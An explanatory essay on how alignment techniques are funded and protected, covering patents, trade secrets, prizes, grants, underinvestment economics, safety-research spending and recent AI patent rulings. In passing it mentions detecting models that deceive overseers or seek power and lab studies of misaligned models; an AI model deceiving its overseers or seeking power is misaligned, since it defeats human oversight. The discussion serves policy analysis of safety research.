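# Should Alignment Techniques Be Patented, Pooled, Prized or Freely Shared?

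## What are the choices when someone finds a way to make AI safer?

An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system do what its developers or users intend, or for checking whether it does. These techniques cost money to find but can be cheap to copy. Whoever finds one has to decide whether to patent it, keep it secret, share it with a group of other owners or publish it for everyone. Someone also has to decide how to fund the research. Both decisions matter for safety, because a technique does less good if only one frontier developer (one of the companies that train the most capable AI models) uses it.

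Definitions of alignment differ a little. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) count a system as aligned when it acts as its developer intended. This is usually what the user wants too, but a company that offers a chatbot to the public will generally bar it from producing illegal or hateful content, even if a user asks for it. They also distinguish work that makes a system more aligned from work, such as testing, that only helps people notice a misaligned system before they release it. Both kinds raise the same questions of money and access, and the term "alignment technique" covers both.

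The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, identifies reinforcement learning from human feedback as the principal training method. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answers that rate well. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also trains on a written constitution that describes the values and conduct it wants from Claude. Claude uses the constitution to generate practice conversations and to rank possible answers.

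An interpretability tool helps researchers examine the numbers inside a trained model and work out how it produces its answers. One hope is to detect when a model is deceiving people, but methods for this are not yet reliable.

A safety test, or evaluation, checks what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack. Companies and governments rely partly on these tests in decisions about releasing a model.

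### Why anyone could use a technique, and how an owner can stop them

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to stop anyone from using. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, illustrates how a good can have one of these properties without the other. A stable climate has both. Fish in the open ocean are hard to keep any boat from taking, but each catch leaves fewer for others. A satellite network can serve one more customer without taking anything from the rest, but its operator can shut out people who do not pay. Economists call this a club good.

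One person's use of knowledge never leaves less of it for others. The economist Joseph Stiglitz contrasts knowledge with a chair, which only one person can sit in, and compares it to Thomas Jefferson's candle, which lights another without losing any of its own light. In *Economic Foundations of Intellectual Property Rights* (2008), he argues that if one more user costs nothing, charging any price is inefficient because it excludes people who would have benefited at no expense to anyone else. Safety tests are a partial exception. If a test's questions get into a model's training data, the model's later scores will make it look better than it is, so a test can lose some of its value when it circulates.

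Whether knowledge has the second property depends on law and habit. Suppose a developer finds a better way to train models to refuse dangerous requests. It can apply for a patent, a right that a government grants for a limited term to stop others from using an invention. In return, the developer must disclose enough for others to replicate the invention, though Stiglitz remarks that firms often try to disclose as little as possible. Anyone may read the patent, but only the owner and its licensees may use the method. The developer can instead hold the method as a trade secret, which is valuable knowledge that its owner protects by keeping it confidential, with no fixed term. Secrecy keeps the method from rivals unless they discover it independently, in which case the owner has no claim against them.

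Secrecy is often the default because it requires no application or announcement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring.

A patent or secrecy can turn an alignment technique into something like a club good, but it is much harder to exclude people from the safety the technique produces. A person who has never used a chatbot is better off if chatbots refuse to help with weapons, and pays nothing for it. Economists call this a spillover: a benefit of research that goes to someone other than its funder. Spillovers are the usual reason to suspect that companies will do too little research of this kind, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) raises the same suspicion about exploratory safety research in particular. But Guest and colleagues point out that better alignment also makes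 a product more useful, so companies already have good reason to pay for alignment research.

### Six arrangements

A patent makes the users of an invention pay for it, through licence fees or higher prices on products that contain it. The reward grows with what users will pay, so no official has to guess what the invention is worth. For alignment techniques, that reward may be too small, because the people who gain most from a safer model may be bystanders who don't pay for it.

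A company that keeps its method as a trade secret funds the research itself and hopes to earn the money back by selling a better product than its rivals.

Patent pools and patent commons mainly affect access to existing techniques. In a pool, several owners license their patents together, usually for a shared royalty, so a company that needs them all can sign one agreement. In a commons, owners let others use their patents without paying royalties. Some commons are open only to members and some to everyone.

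A prize is a sum that a sponsor pays to whoever reaches a stated goal. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Ansari XPRIZE, which offered $10 million for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach an altitude of 100 kilometres twice in two weeks. A sponsor can also reward the best entrant instead of the first to reach a set goal, as the US defence research agency DARPA did when it paid $2 million to the team whose driverless vehicle completed a desert course fastest.

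An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy or subsidise it if it meets a set specification. The best-known case is a $1.5 billion commitment through the vaccine alliance Gavi to subsidise future purchases of pneumococcal vaccine. Unlike a prize winner, who collects a lump sum once the invention works, a company relying on a purchase commitment earns money only as people take up the product.

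The last arrangement is a grant with free publication. A government or charity pays researchers to do the work, and the researchers publish whatever they find.

| Arrangement | Who pays | When they pay | Who may use the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | Users, through licence fees or higher prices | After the invention works, until the patent expires | The owner and its licensees; everyone after expiry |
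| Trade secret | The finder, which hopes to recover the cost from its customers | Before the result | The finder, and anyone who discovers it independently |
| Patent pool | Licensees, usually through a shared royalty | After the inventions exist | Companies that take the pool's licence |
| Patent commons | The owners, who give up royalties | Before the result, when they fund their own research | Members or everyone, depending on the rules |
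| Prize | A government, charity or company | After someone reaches the goal | Whoever the prize rules allow |
| Advance market commitment | The sponsor, often alongside the buyers | After the product exists, as buyers take it up | Buyers of the product; the maker may keep its patent |
| Grant with free publication | Taxpayers or donors | Before or during the research | Everyone |

### Paying for attempts or paying for results

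The largest practical difference, which is easy to miss in the column on timing, is between push and pull funding. With push funding, such as a grant, a sponsor pays for research whatever the result. With pull funding, such as a prize or a purchase commitment, the sponsor pays only for a result. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Market Shaping*, borrowing from the University of Chicago's Market Shaping Accelerator, describes push funding as paying for inputs and pull funding as paying for outputs and outcomes.

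In theory, a grant and a prize can be worth exactly the same to a researcher, as the legal scholar Lisa Larrimore Ouellette shows in *Innovation Law Beyond IP* (2014). In her example, a project has a 1-in-10 chance of success, and its expected cost is $1 more than the researcher could expect to earn from it unaided. A $1 grant closes the gap, and so does a $10 prize, because a tenth of $10 is $1. A researcher who cares about the average payoff but not about risk should be indifferent between them.

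Few researchers are in that position. A prize comes late, if at all, and somebody has to finance the work in the meantime. If the researcher in Ouellette's example has to raise money at 10 per cent a year and wait five years for a decision, the prize has to rise from $10 to about $16 to be worth the same. Clancy and colleagues note that private firms, startups and university labs typically pay more for capital than governments do, so a long wait makes pull funding expensive. It can also exclude capable teams that have no cash. Paying in stages, as a project meets agreed milestones, reduces the problem.

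A prize sponsor pays nothing for failure and does not need to know in advance who is good, because teams that believe they can do the work put themselves forward. However, nobody coordinates them, so several may spend years on the same idea.

Pull funding also requires a description of success that a judge could apply. A grant can simply aim to "improve pandemic preparedness", but a prize needs a target more like a vaccine with a stated effectiveness against named groups of viruses. Otherwise the sponsor can avoid paying, and researchers who foresee this will hold back. Clancy and colleagues use AI safety as an example of a problem that people can name without being able to describe a solution, because nobody can yet specify a verifiably safe system or a test for one. That is a serious difficulty for pull funding of alignment in general, though perhaps less so for a narrow technique with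 a measurable effect.

Tax credits for research are another kind of push funding. Ouellette put the cost of the two main American tax breaks at more than $10 billion a year in 2014. Taxpayers pay, but the company chooses the project and decides afterwards whether to share what it found. *Beyond the Patents-Prizes Debate* (Hemel and Ouellette, 2013) suggests that credits may suit innovators who know their own prospects better than officials do and have trouble raising money, while grants may suit fields where the government can judge projects better.

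### Two tests

Any of these arrangements has to pass two tests. Does it get the research done? And does it get the result used?

An example from Stiglitz shows why one test is not enough. In Britain, small boys used to climb chimneys to clean them, which ruined their health, but leaving chimneys dirty risked fires. A learned society offered a prize for a mechanical way to do the job, and an inventor produced one. A patent might have led to the same device, but its owner might then have charged so much that only rich families could afford it, while boys went on climbing everyone else's chimneys. The patent would have matched the prize on the first test, whether the device gets invented, but lost on the second, whether it gets widely used.

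A patent rewards the inventor by restricting use of the technique. Free publication lets anyone use it but leaves the researcher with nothing to sell. Trade secrecy may reward the owner quite well if the technique gives them an advantage with customers, but it does little to help others use it, almost by design.

The second test is diffusion, the spread of a technique to those who could use it. This depends on whether they have permission to use it, the skill to apply it and a reason to bother. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs are very effective against misuse but need extra computing power, and tools that offer more rigorous proof of safety are rarely competitive on performance. A developer might turn down such a technique even if it were free. A patented method with a modest fee and a good engineering team supporting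 it could spread further than a free one that exists only as a paper.

### Who owns the technique and who paid for it are separate choices

*Innovation Policy Pluralism* (Hemel and Ouellette, 2019) argues that intellectual property combines a way of rewarding the producer (the market pays) with a way of allocating access (users must pay). A government can keep either one and replace the other, although people often assume that patents mean restricted use and public money means free use.

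Kevin Collins, reviewing the article for the online law journal Jotwell, describes one such recombination, in which the government buys each patent at its market price as soon as it is issued and then lets everyone use the invention for free. The inventor earns as much as the patent would have brought in, and the public gets the same access as if a grant had funded the work. Partial versions are also possible, such as a grant that covers some of the research costs combined with a weaker patent than usual.

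The same separation applies to the other options in the table. A prize sponsor can require the winner to publish the invention, or can let the winner keep both the prize money and a patent. A government that funds research can give away the findings or charge a licence fee for them. A purchase commitment can fail to secure lasting access if the sponsor neglects it. Stiglitz objects that the guaranteed funds then under discussion for malaria or AIDS drugs would let the maker keep its monopoly, so any country that still needed the drug after the fund ran out would have to pay the full monopoly price. He would rather spend the same money on a prize or on buying the patent outright.

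Privately funded research can also become free to use. In the 1950s, the settlement of an American antitrust case required AT&T to make its patents available to anyone who wanted them, although the company had paid for the research. Anthropic voluntarily released *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) under a public-domain dedication, which lets anyone use the text for any purpose without asking. The release doesn't cover the software and data the company uses to train Claude on the document, so a rival that wanted to copy the whole technique would need to build its own.

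These choices can be mixed only up to a point. An owner who earns money by charging for access loses that income when access becomes free, and must fund further research some other way. A company that licenses its patents for free must make its money from its products. A government that buys out a patent to give the technique away must find the purchase price and work out what the market would have paid.

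## Would companies do too little alignment research on their own?

A company pays for research when it expects to earn back more than the research costs. Society also gains from the spillovers, so a project can be well worth doing even if it loses money for the company. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that a market economy will do too little research of most kinds, especially basic research. It is less clear how far this applies to alignment, since a better-behaved AI system is also a better product.

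### A technique worth finding that nobody finds

Suppose an alignment technique costs $30 million to find. Five companies could use it, and it is worth $12 million to each. One of them has the researchers to find it. Each company that adopts the technique also makes people outside the industry safer, which is worth $20 million to those people.

If all five companies adopt the technique, they gain 60 and outsiders gain 100, for a total benefit of 160. But if the company that finds it earns nothing from the other four, that company would spend 30 to gain 12. It would lose 18, so it does not invest, and society misses out on a net gain of 130. The research would be worth doing even if no rival copied it, because one company's gain of 12 and the outsiders' gain of 20 add up to 32, which is more than the cost of 30.

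If the five companies split the cost at 6 each, each would end up 6 ahead. However, a company that refused to pay and copied the result would end up 12 ahead. Blomquist and colleagues expect this free-riding from countries and research institutes as well as companies.

Alternatively, the finder could sell what it knows. It needs only 18 of the 48 that the technique is worth to the other four. But Arrow explains why information is hard to sell. Buyers cannot tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for nothing. The first buyer can reproduce it cheaply and compete with the seller. Employees change jobs and take what they know with them. Legal protection helps only in part. If someone discovers that a metal resists high heat, the discovery may lead a second inventor to test related metals, and no workable patent system could charge the second inventor for the hint.

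Basic research suffers most, because its main use is as a starting point for more research. An account of why models sometimes deceive people might help dozens of later projects without being a product. Whoever developed it could profit by keeping it from others, but that would slow the later projects.

Arrow's argument also rests on risk. Nobody can predict what research will find, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. If the technique in the example had only a 1-in-4 chance of working, its expected benefit would be 40, still more than its cost, but the finder's expected gain would fall to 3. A large corporation can spread the risk across many projects, so this part of the argument applies less to a frontier developer than to a small laboratory.

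Even an inventor who could charge every user would not always collect the full benefit. Arrow considers an invention that lowers the cost of making something. If the cost falls from 10 to 8, the inventor can charge producers a royalty of 2 and keep the whole saving, while customers go on paying 10. If the cost falls from 10 to 2, the inventor may earn most by letting the price drop to, say, 7 and selling more. Customers then keep part of the benefit. He tentatively suggests that this biases markets against major inventions.

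### When an accident hurts other people

In the example, the company that finds the technique could not close the whole gap by charging its rivals. Even if it collected everything the technique was worth to them, it would get only 60 of the 160, because the other 100 goes to people who have no contract with any of the companies.

Those figures could come from a serious accident that would do 320 of damage. The company responsible would bear 120 of this through lost customers, lawsuits and repairs, and outsiders would bear 200. A technique that cuts the chance of an accident by ten percentage points is then worth 12 to the company and 20 to everyone else. If the law made the company pay for all the damage, the technique would be worth 32 to it, and it would do the research without help.

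The same gap also reduces adoption. If the technique cost 15 in extra computing power to run, no company would adopt it, even if the technique itself were free, although each adoption would bring 32 in benefits.

Guest and colleagues say one reason to expect companies to neglect work on large-scale risks is that a developer may capture much of the value of its systems without bearing a matching share of the harm from a catastrophe. They say they have not tried to measure the difference.

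They also describe a way alignment research could make things worse, which they call the dangerous valley. Suppose a riskier system has a 50 per cent chance of causing the accident above. Releasing it would earn the company 50 and cost it an expected 60, so the company holds it back. A new technique then lowers the chance to 40 per cent, which cuts the company's expected loss to 48, and it releases the system. But the expected damage to everyone is 128, far more than the company's 50 plus any likely benefit to its customers. Guest and colleagues therefore want support for research to be combined with checks on release, such as a licence that a regulator can refuse.

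### What companies will pay for anyway

The case against Arrow's conclusion is that many alignment techniques earn back their cost by improving products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model more likely to decline harmful requests, but researchers have also used it to make models better at summarising text. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced debate between AI systems as a safety technique in 2018, and Guest and colleagues note that the same paper describes how debate can make image classification more accurate. If the technique in the example improved a product enough to be worth 40 to its finder, the finder would pay the 30 and would not much care who else benefited.

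Larger companies also have more reason to fund alignment research themselves. The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for actors with enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others do. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to powerful states, but it could also fit a dominant AI company. A company with three times the business of the one in the example might gain 36 from the same technique and pay for it alone. One funder can be enough to produce a research breakthrough that others can then use.

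So the answer differs by technique. The table sorts some techniques by how much of their value the company that finds them is likely to capture. The order is a judgement, since nobody has measured these shares.

| Technique | Why a company would or wouldn't pay | Value the finder captures |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions accurately | Customers notice immediately and pay for it | Most |
| Refusing harmful requests | It avoids scandals and lawsuits, though bystanders gain too | A fair part |
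| Monitoring AI agents at work | Mistakes cost the company and its business customers money | A fair part |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | It informs release decisions, but a bad result can delay a product | Little |
| Detecting a model that seeks power or deceives its overseers | Few customers would notice the difference | Little |
| Creating misaligned models in the laboratory to study how they fail | There is no product, and the lessons help every developer | Very little |

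Some techniques belong in more than one row. Honesty research, for example, includes making a model answer everyday questions truthfully, which customers will pay for, and catching a model that misleads its developers only in rare circumstances, which customers have less reason to pay for. Guest and colleagues report that their reviewers disagreed about which kinds of work reduce risk most relative to how much they increase usefulness. A technique can also become commercial when customers start asking for it after an accident.

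Companies also have trouble measuring the benefits of techniques that earn them little. A company quickly learns whether users like a new model, but it may never learn whether a technique prevented a rare disaster, so a manager has little evidence that the money was well spent. Competition makes the problem worse. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according to industry insiders, the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

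Guest and colleagues conclude that governments and charities should favour work that reduces risk a lot relative to how much it improves the product. A grant for better instruction-following might replace money that a company would have spent anyway, while a grant for laboratory studies of misaligned models is more likely to fund work that would not otherwise happen.

### Who pays for safety research now

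Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that frontier developers publish how they divide their computing power among different kinds of work, and includes a snapshot of the company's own figures. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's computing power for research and development from 13 to 20 July.

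The 6 per cent figure covers one week at one company, but it is well below two well-known targets. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI over four years. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Neither target is an estimate of what more research would achieve, so falling short of them doesn't prove that 6 per cent is too little.

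Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to model the return directly. A company divides its compute among making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. It starts with shares of 50, 5 and 45 per cent and takes 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top human experts. In one scenario, this split leads to a 75 per cent chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Gan then moves compute from customers to safety research, especially in the early months, so that customers receive 11.5 per cent less service over that period. The chance of losing control falls to 51 per cent. If it starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent.

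Gan stresses that these numbers follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. Still, even a small fraction of that effect would benefit the public enormously, and most of the benefit would never appear in the company's accounts. The model also starts with safety at about 9 per cent of research compute (5 out of 55), which is more than Anthropic reported for its week in July, if the two count safety work the same way.

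Companies might do enough alignment research on their own. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) offer a definition but admit that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect one. They worry that companies would relabel their work to suit a rule. A developer could therefore increase the share of its work classed as safety without doing anything new. Blomquist and colleagues consider monitoring tools and test procedures easier to separate from capabilities work than improvements in reliability.

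Even a small share of a frontier developer's budget is a lot of money. According to a chart in R&D World, Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. If safety's share of that spending matched its 6 per cent share of compute, which is only a rough assumption, it got about $580 million in those six months.

That would be slightly more than the main charities in the field gave in 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest that relies partly on best guesses, lists grants totaling about $550 million for that year and nearly $1.8 billion expected for 2026. One funder, Coefficient Giving, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. Some money is counted twice because funders give through one another, and not all of it pays for technical research. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million also covers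 biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

Governments also fund alignment research, through national AI safety institutes and programmes such as the UK's Alignment Project. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that government funding for the field overtook philanthropy around 2023, though charities' plans for 2026 may have reversed that. Public funding for AI in general is modest compared with private investment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts $20.4 billion in American government contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024, against $285.9 billion of private investment in the United States in 2025 alone.

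Some private investors expect safety work to make a profit. The LessWrong analysis counted about $268 million of venture capital in safety startups. It also found that interpretability attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. One likely explanation is that companies and universities pay for most interpretability research from their own budgets. Grant totals therefore leave out much of the research, and published papers leave out whatever companies keep to themselves, so neither is a good measure of who does the work.

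Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues for outside funding in terms close to Arrow's. The foundation says the leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, but often have weaker incentives to fund basic work that comes before any product, especially when the benefits are widely spread or far off. It calls such advances a "global public good" and funds academics and nonprofits to make them. The foundation is hardly neutral about its own programme, but its argument fits both Arrow's theory and the spending figures. The programme is also small for the gap the foundation describes, as the bulletin lists $10 million for 2025 and an expected $20 million for 2026.

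These figures suggest that companies do not ignore safety, but companies may still do too little research on risks that customers cannot see. None of the figures separates that research from safety work that improves the product, which could make up almost all of a "safety" total. The case for a shortage still rests more on Arrow's reasoning than on measurement.

Calling safety a public good could even discourage companies from paying for it. Blomquist and colleagues warn that a company may invest less if everyone expects it to share its results and bear the cost alone.

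### Would cheaper research solve the problem?

AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research, which could make some neglected projects feasible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. By September, the company said Claude was leading about a quarter of its research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

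The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 test in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an open-ended safety research problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings. The agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of it in a week.

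If AI cut the cost of the example technique from 30 to 10, the finder would gain more than it spent and would go ahead. A cut to 15 would not be enough. If the finder gained only 1 from a project, the cost would have to fall more than thirtyfold.

Cheap labour doesn't make research free, because experiments need compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

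software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI multiplied labour by ten and compute stayed the same, progress would be only about 3.5 times as fast. The evaluation group METR had estimated that AI itself caused 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli estimates that AI caused less than half of it, after allowing for the extra compute the company would have added in response.

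AI also lowers the cost of making models more capable. Safety research and capability research use the same chips, so if both became twice as productive, a profit-seeking company would still give the chips to whichever earned more. More safety research would get done, but it would not necessarily catch up with the systems it was meant to make safe.

The cost of research on risks that customers can't yet see may also fall more slowly, because such research often lacks a clear score. The agents in the April experiment could be scored on how far they closed a performance gap. In July, Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents work that was harder to score, in a study that MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes. The agents got the central questions from two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute, and the papers' original researchers judged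 whether the results were good enough to publish. Such judging takes experts' time even when the AI labour is cheap.

Cheaper research may help outsiders more than it changes companies' priorities. Manifund, a small grant platform in the funder bulletin, made 234 grants worth about $6 million in 2025, or roughly $26,000 each. A grant of that size would have covered the compute for the April experiment. Outside researchers would still need access to strong models and to what the companies have learned about using them, which the companies have reasons to protect. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

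## Can an alignment technique be patented, and do AI companies patent them?

In the earlier example of a $30 million technique, the company that developed it needed to collect only $18 million from four rivals, to whom the technique was worth $48 million in total. A patent is the obvious way to make the rivals pay. American law allows patents on many alignment techniques if the inventor applies in time and claims a specific improvement to how a model works. Frontier developers have made little use of such patents, with Google DeepMind the main exception. They mostly patent products, publish a good deal of their alignment research, and keep much of the rest secret.

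A patent has a specification, which describes the invention, and claims, which list the exact steps or components that others may not use without permission. A rival infringes only by using every element of a claim, so replacing one step can avoid infringement. Before granting a patent, an examiner checks that the claims cover an eligible kind of invention, that the invention is new and not obvious, and that the specification explains it well enough.

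### The bar on abstract ideas

American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, which include mathematics. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected patents on using a computer as a middleman to reduce the risk that one side of a trade fails to pay. The Court held that the patents claimed an abstract idea and added nothing inventive beyond running it on an ordinary computer. Training a model is largely arithmetic on a computer, so the ruling put many machine-learning patents in doubt.

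In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for American patent cases, struck down patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and television broadcasts. Recentive had applied standard machine learning to a new kind of data without improving the machine learning itself. A claim to "training a model to be honest with a standard reward model" could fail for the same reason, because only the purpose of the training would be new.

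*Ex parte Desjardins*, which a panel at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) decided in September 2025, was better news for inventors. It concerned a DeepMind training method. A model that learns a second task tends to get worse at the first. As Crowell & Moring's *More Than Math* describes the claims, the method trains a model on one task and measures how important each parameter is to it. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.) Training on the second task then avoids large changes to the important ones. In the version DeepMind researchers published, training tries to minimise roughly this quantity:

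error on the second task + λ × Σ importanceᵢ × (new valueᵢ − old valueᵢ)²

The sum runs over all the parameters, and λ sets how strongly training preserves what the model has already learned. Changing a parameter with an importance of 10 adds ten times the penalty of the same change to one with an importance of 1. DeepMind was trying to prevent forgetting in general, but a developer might use the same idea to teach a model new skills without weakening its refusals of dangerous requests.

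The office's appeal board had rejected the claims in *Ex parte Desjardins* as mathematical calculations on a generic computer, according to Law360's *USPTO Panel's Reversal Signals A Shift On AI Patents*. The panel reversed that finding because the method improved the model's own operation. Foley & Lardner's *From Abstract to Applied* notes that John Squires, the office's director, wrote the decision. In November 2025 the office made the decision precedential, so it binds later appeal panels. Crowell & Moring report that it also led to changes in the examiners' manual. JD Supra's *The recent expansion of patent eligibility for AI inventions before the USPTO* describes one early result, *Ex parte Mittal*, in which the board relied on *Desjardins* to accept a method of retraining a model already in use.

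*Desjardins* does not bind the courts, so they could still invalidate a patent the office grants under it. The decision is consistent with *Recentive*, since DeepMind improved machine learning and Recentive only used it. But that distinction is hard to apply to alignment, because a judge could see a more honest model either as a better model or as an ordinary model trained towards a different goal.

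One examiner took a view closer to the second. Prosecution Insights, a website that collects patent examination records, reproduces the rejection of a claim that covered gathering user feedback and then performing reinforcement learning from human feedback with a reward model. The examiner classed this as commercial behaviour, much like collecting customer reviews, and decided that mentioning human-feedback training did not make the claim patentable. An applicant would do better to claim a specific change to the training and explain what it improves.

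The European Patent Office asks for a "technical effect". Using a computer avoids the European exclusion of mathematics and software, but examiners judging whether an invention is obvious count only the features that help solve a technical problem. Their guidelines treat sorting text by its content as a linguistic purpose rather than a technical one, which could prevent a patent on a classifier that flags hateful messages. In 2022 a European appeal board rejected Mitsubishi's claim to a neural network with fewer connections because it was not persuaded that the saving in storage and computation amounted to a technical effect. A method for stopping a robot before it hits someone should be easier to patent.

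### Why publishing first can block a patent

An invention must be new on the date of the application, and the inventor's own paper can count against it. In the United States, inventors have one year after publishing to apply. The European Patent Convention has no general grace period. It exempts earlier disclosures only in narrow cases, such as publication in breach of confidence, and only if the application follows within six months.

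On 15 December 2022, Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which describes training a model on a written constitution. If Anthropic had not already applied for a patent, it lost most of its European rights that day and had until 15 December 2023 to apply in the United States. Patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, so even a last-minute one should have appeared by the middle of 2025. But *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (July 2026), a study by the patent-analytics firm PatentVest, attributes only one patent family (a group of filings on the same invention) to Anthropic's own filing, and it covers an agent that operates a computer. Anthropic therefore seems not to have applied for a patent on its constitutional training method.

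Publishing a technique also stops rivals from patenting it. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a paper showing that people could train an AI system by choosing between pairs of short clips of its behaviour. Nobody who applied after that could patent the basic method, unless they qualified for the American grace period. A developer that wants a technique to stay free can therefore publish it, at almost no cost, in enough detail for others to use.

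This protection doesn't stop a rival from patenting an improvement, such as a better way to choose which answers people compare. A rival may also have already applied without anyone knowing, since applications stay confidential at first. In another rejection on Prosecution Insights, an examiner refused claims on generating tested prompt templates because an earlier application by an inventor named Zha already described them. The rule the examiner quoted covers applications that someone else filed earlier, even if they became public only later.

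### Obviousness and disclosure

A new invention can be refused a patent as obvious if it is too small a step from what skilled people already knew. DeepMind's claims in *Desjardins* were patent-eligible, but the USPTO's *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision* (2025) notes that they still stood rejected as obvious. DeepMind had applied in January 2019, according to Mondaq's *Ex parte Desjardins bolsters patent eligibility for AI-related inventions*, so after nearly seven years it had an important ruling in its favor but no patent from that application.

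Obviousness may be the harder test for alignment research, because so much of it is published. An examiner can combine the 2017 paper on human preferences with the 2022 paper on AI feedback and conclude that using an AI to rank a coding agent's answers was an obvious next step. OpenAI has a related problem with its product patents. PatentVest found that the company's own publications were sometimes the closest earlier work.

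The specification must also teach a skilled reader how to use the invention. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), a case about antibodies, the Supreme Court held that a broader claim requires a broader explanation. Someone who found one way to detect deception in a model could not expect to patent every way of detecting it. In Europe, an appeal board in 2020 refused a patent on estimating how much blood the heart pumps, partly because the application did not disclose what data would be suitable for training its neural network. A developer seeking to patent an alignment technique might have to disclose similar details about its data, which may be what it most wants to keep secret.

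### When an AI system makes the invention

Only a human can be an inventor under American law, as the Federal Circuit held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). Stephen Thaler had named an AI system called DABUS as the only inventor on two applications. USPTO guidance from November 2025 treats AI systems as tools, much like laboratory equipment. A person who uses one can still be the inventor if they conceived the invention, meaning they had a definite idea of the complete, working method. This guidance replaced a 2024 version whose test was whether a human had contributed significantly to each claim.

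This could exclude a growing share of alignment research from patenting. The Claude agents in the April 2026 safety test, for example, came up with their own hypotheses. If people only set the goal and read the results, it would be hard to name a person who conceived a resulting technique. Examiners rarely investigate who conceived an invention, but a rival sued over the patent could demand the research records and try to get the patent cancelled. A company that keeps an AI's discovery secret instead doesn't have to name an inventor.

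### Patents and applications on alignment techniques

PatentVest read all 69 patent families that OpenAI owned in July 2026, 49 of which OpenAI had filed itself. It concluded that none covered an alignment method, but that depends on a narrow definition. PatentVest's catalogue includes two applications that describe methods for making an AI system behave as its developer intends. One is for a classifier that detects sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content. The other is for an agent that operates a computer, and it includes a check that reads the model's description of its next action and blocks the action if it looks dangerous.

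DeepMind files more patent applications on training methods. IPQwery's *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, a database listing, shows 418 documents, including a 2025 international application called "Training neural networks using preference feedback". Because the 2017 paper had already described preference training in general, any valid claim in that application must cover something narrower. Three other DeepMind applications have abstracts detailed enough to show their methods.

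| Application | How it works | A possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, two-model generation | An original and a fine-tuned model both score each possible next word, and an adjustable "realignment parameter" sets how to combine the scores | Train one model to the desired strength |
| DeepMind, abstention | The system generates several answers, measures how similar they are and uses a threshold to decide whether to respond | Train a separate model to judge whether an answer is reliable |
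| DeepMind, weight averaging | The developer trains several copies of a model, blends their parameters and repeats | Train a single copy |
| OpenAI, content classifier | A training loop repeatedly cleans its own data and retrains until the results settle | Train once on data that people have checked |
| OpenAI, computer-use agent | A safety layer reads the agent's stated plan before a see-through overlay clicks or types in another program | Build the agent without an overlay |

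The last column is a judgement, and the final claims could be narrower or broader than these descriptions. The owners cannot enforce these applications yet, because an international application must first become a national or regional patent, and a pending American one must pass examination.

If DeepMind obtained a patent on abstention as the abstract describes it, a competitor would need permission to build a chatbot that compares several of its own answers and responds only when they agree closely enough. The competitor could still train its chatbot to say "I don't know". Two-model generation may be harder to replace cheaply, because it lets a developer adjust how strongly fine-tuning affects the answers without retraining the model.

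*A holistic approach to undesired content detection in the real world*, by Markov, Zhang and colleagues, describes OpenAI's moderation classifier, including a training loop designed to find rare kinds of harmful content. OpenAI can patent what the paper discloses only if it applied for an American patent within a year of publication, or for a European patent before publication.

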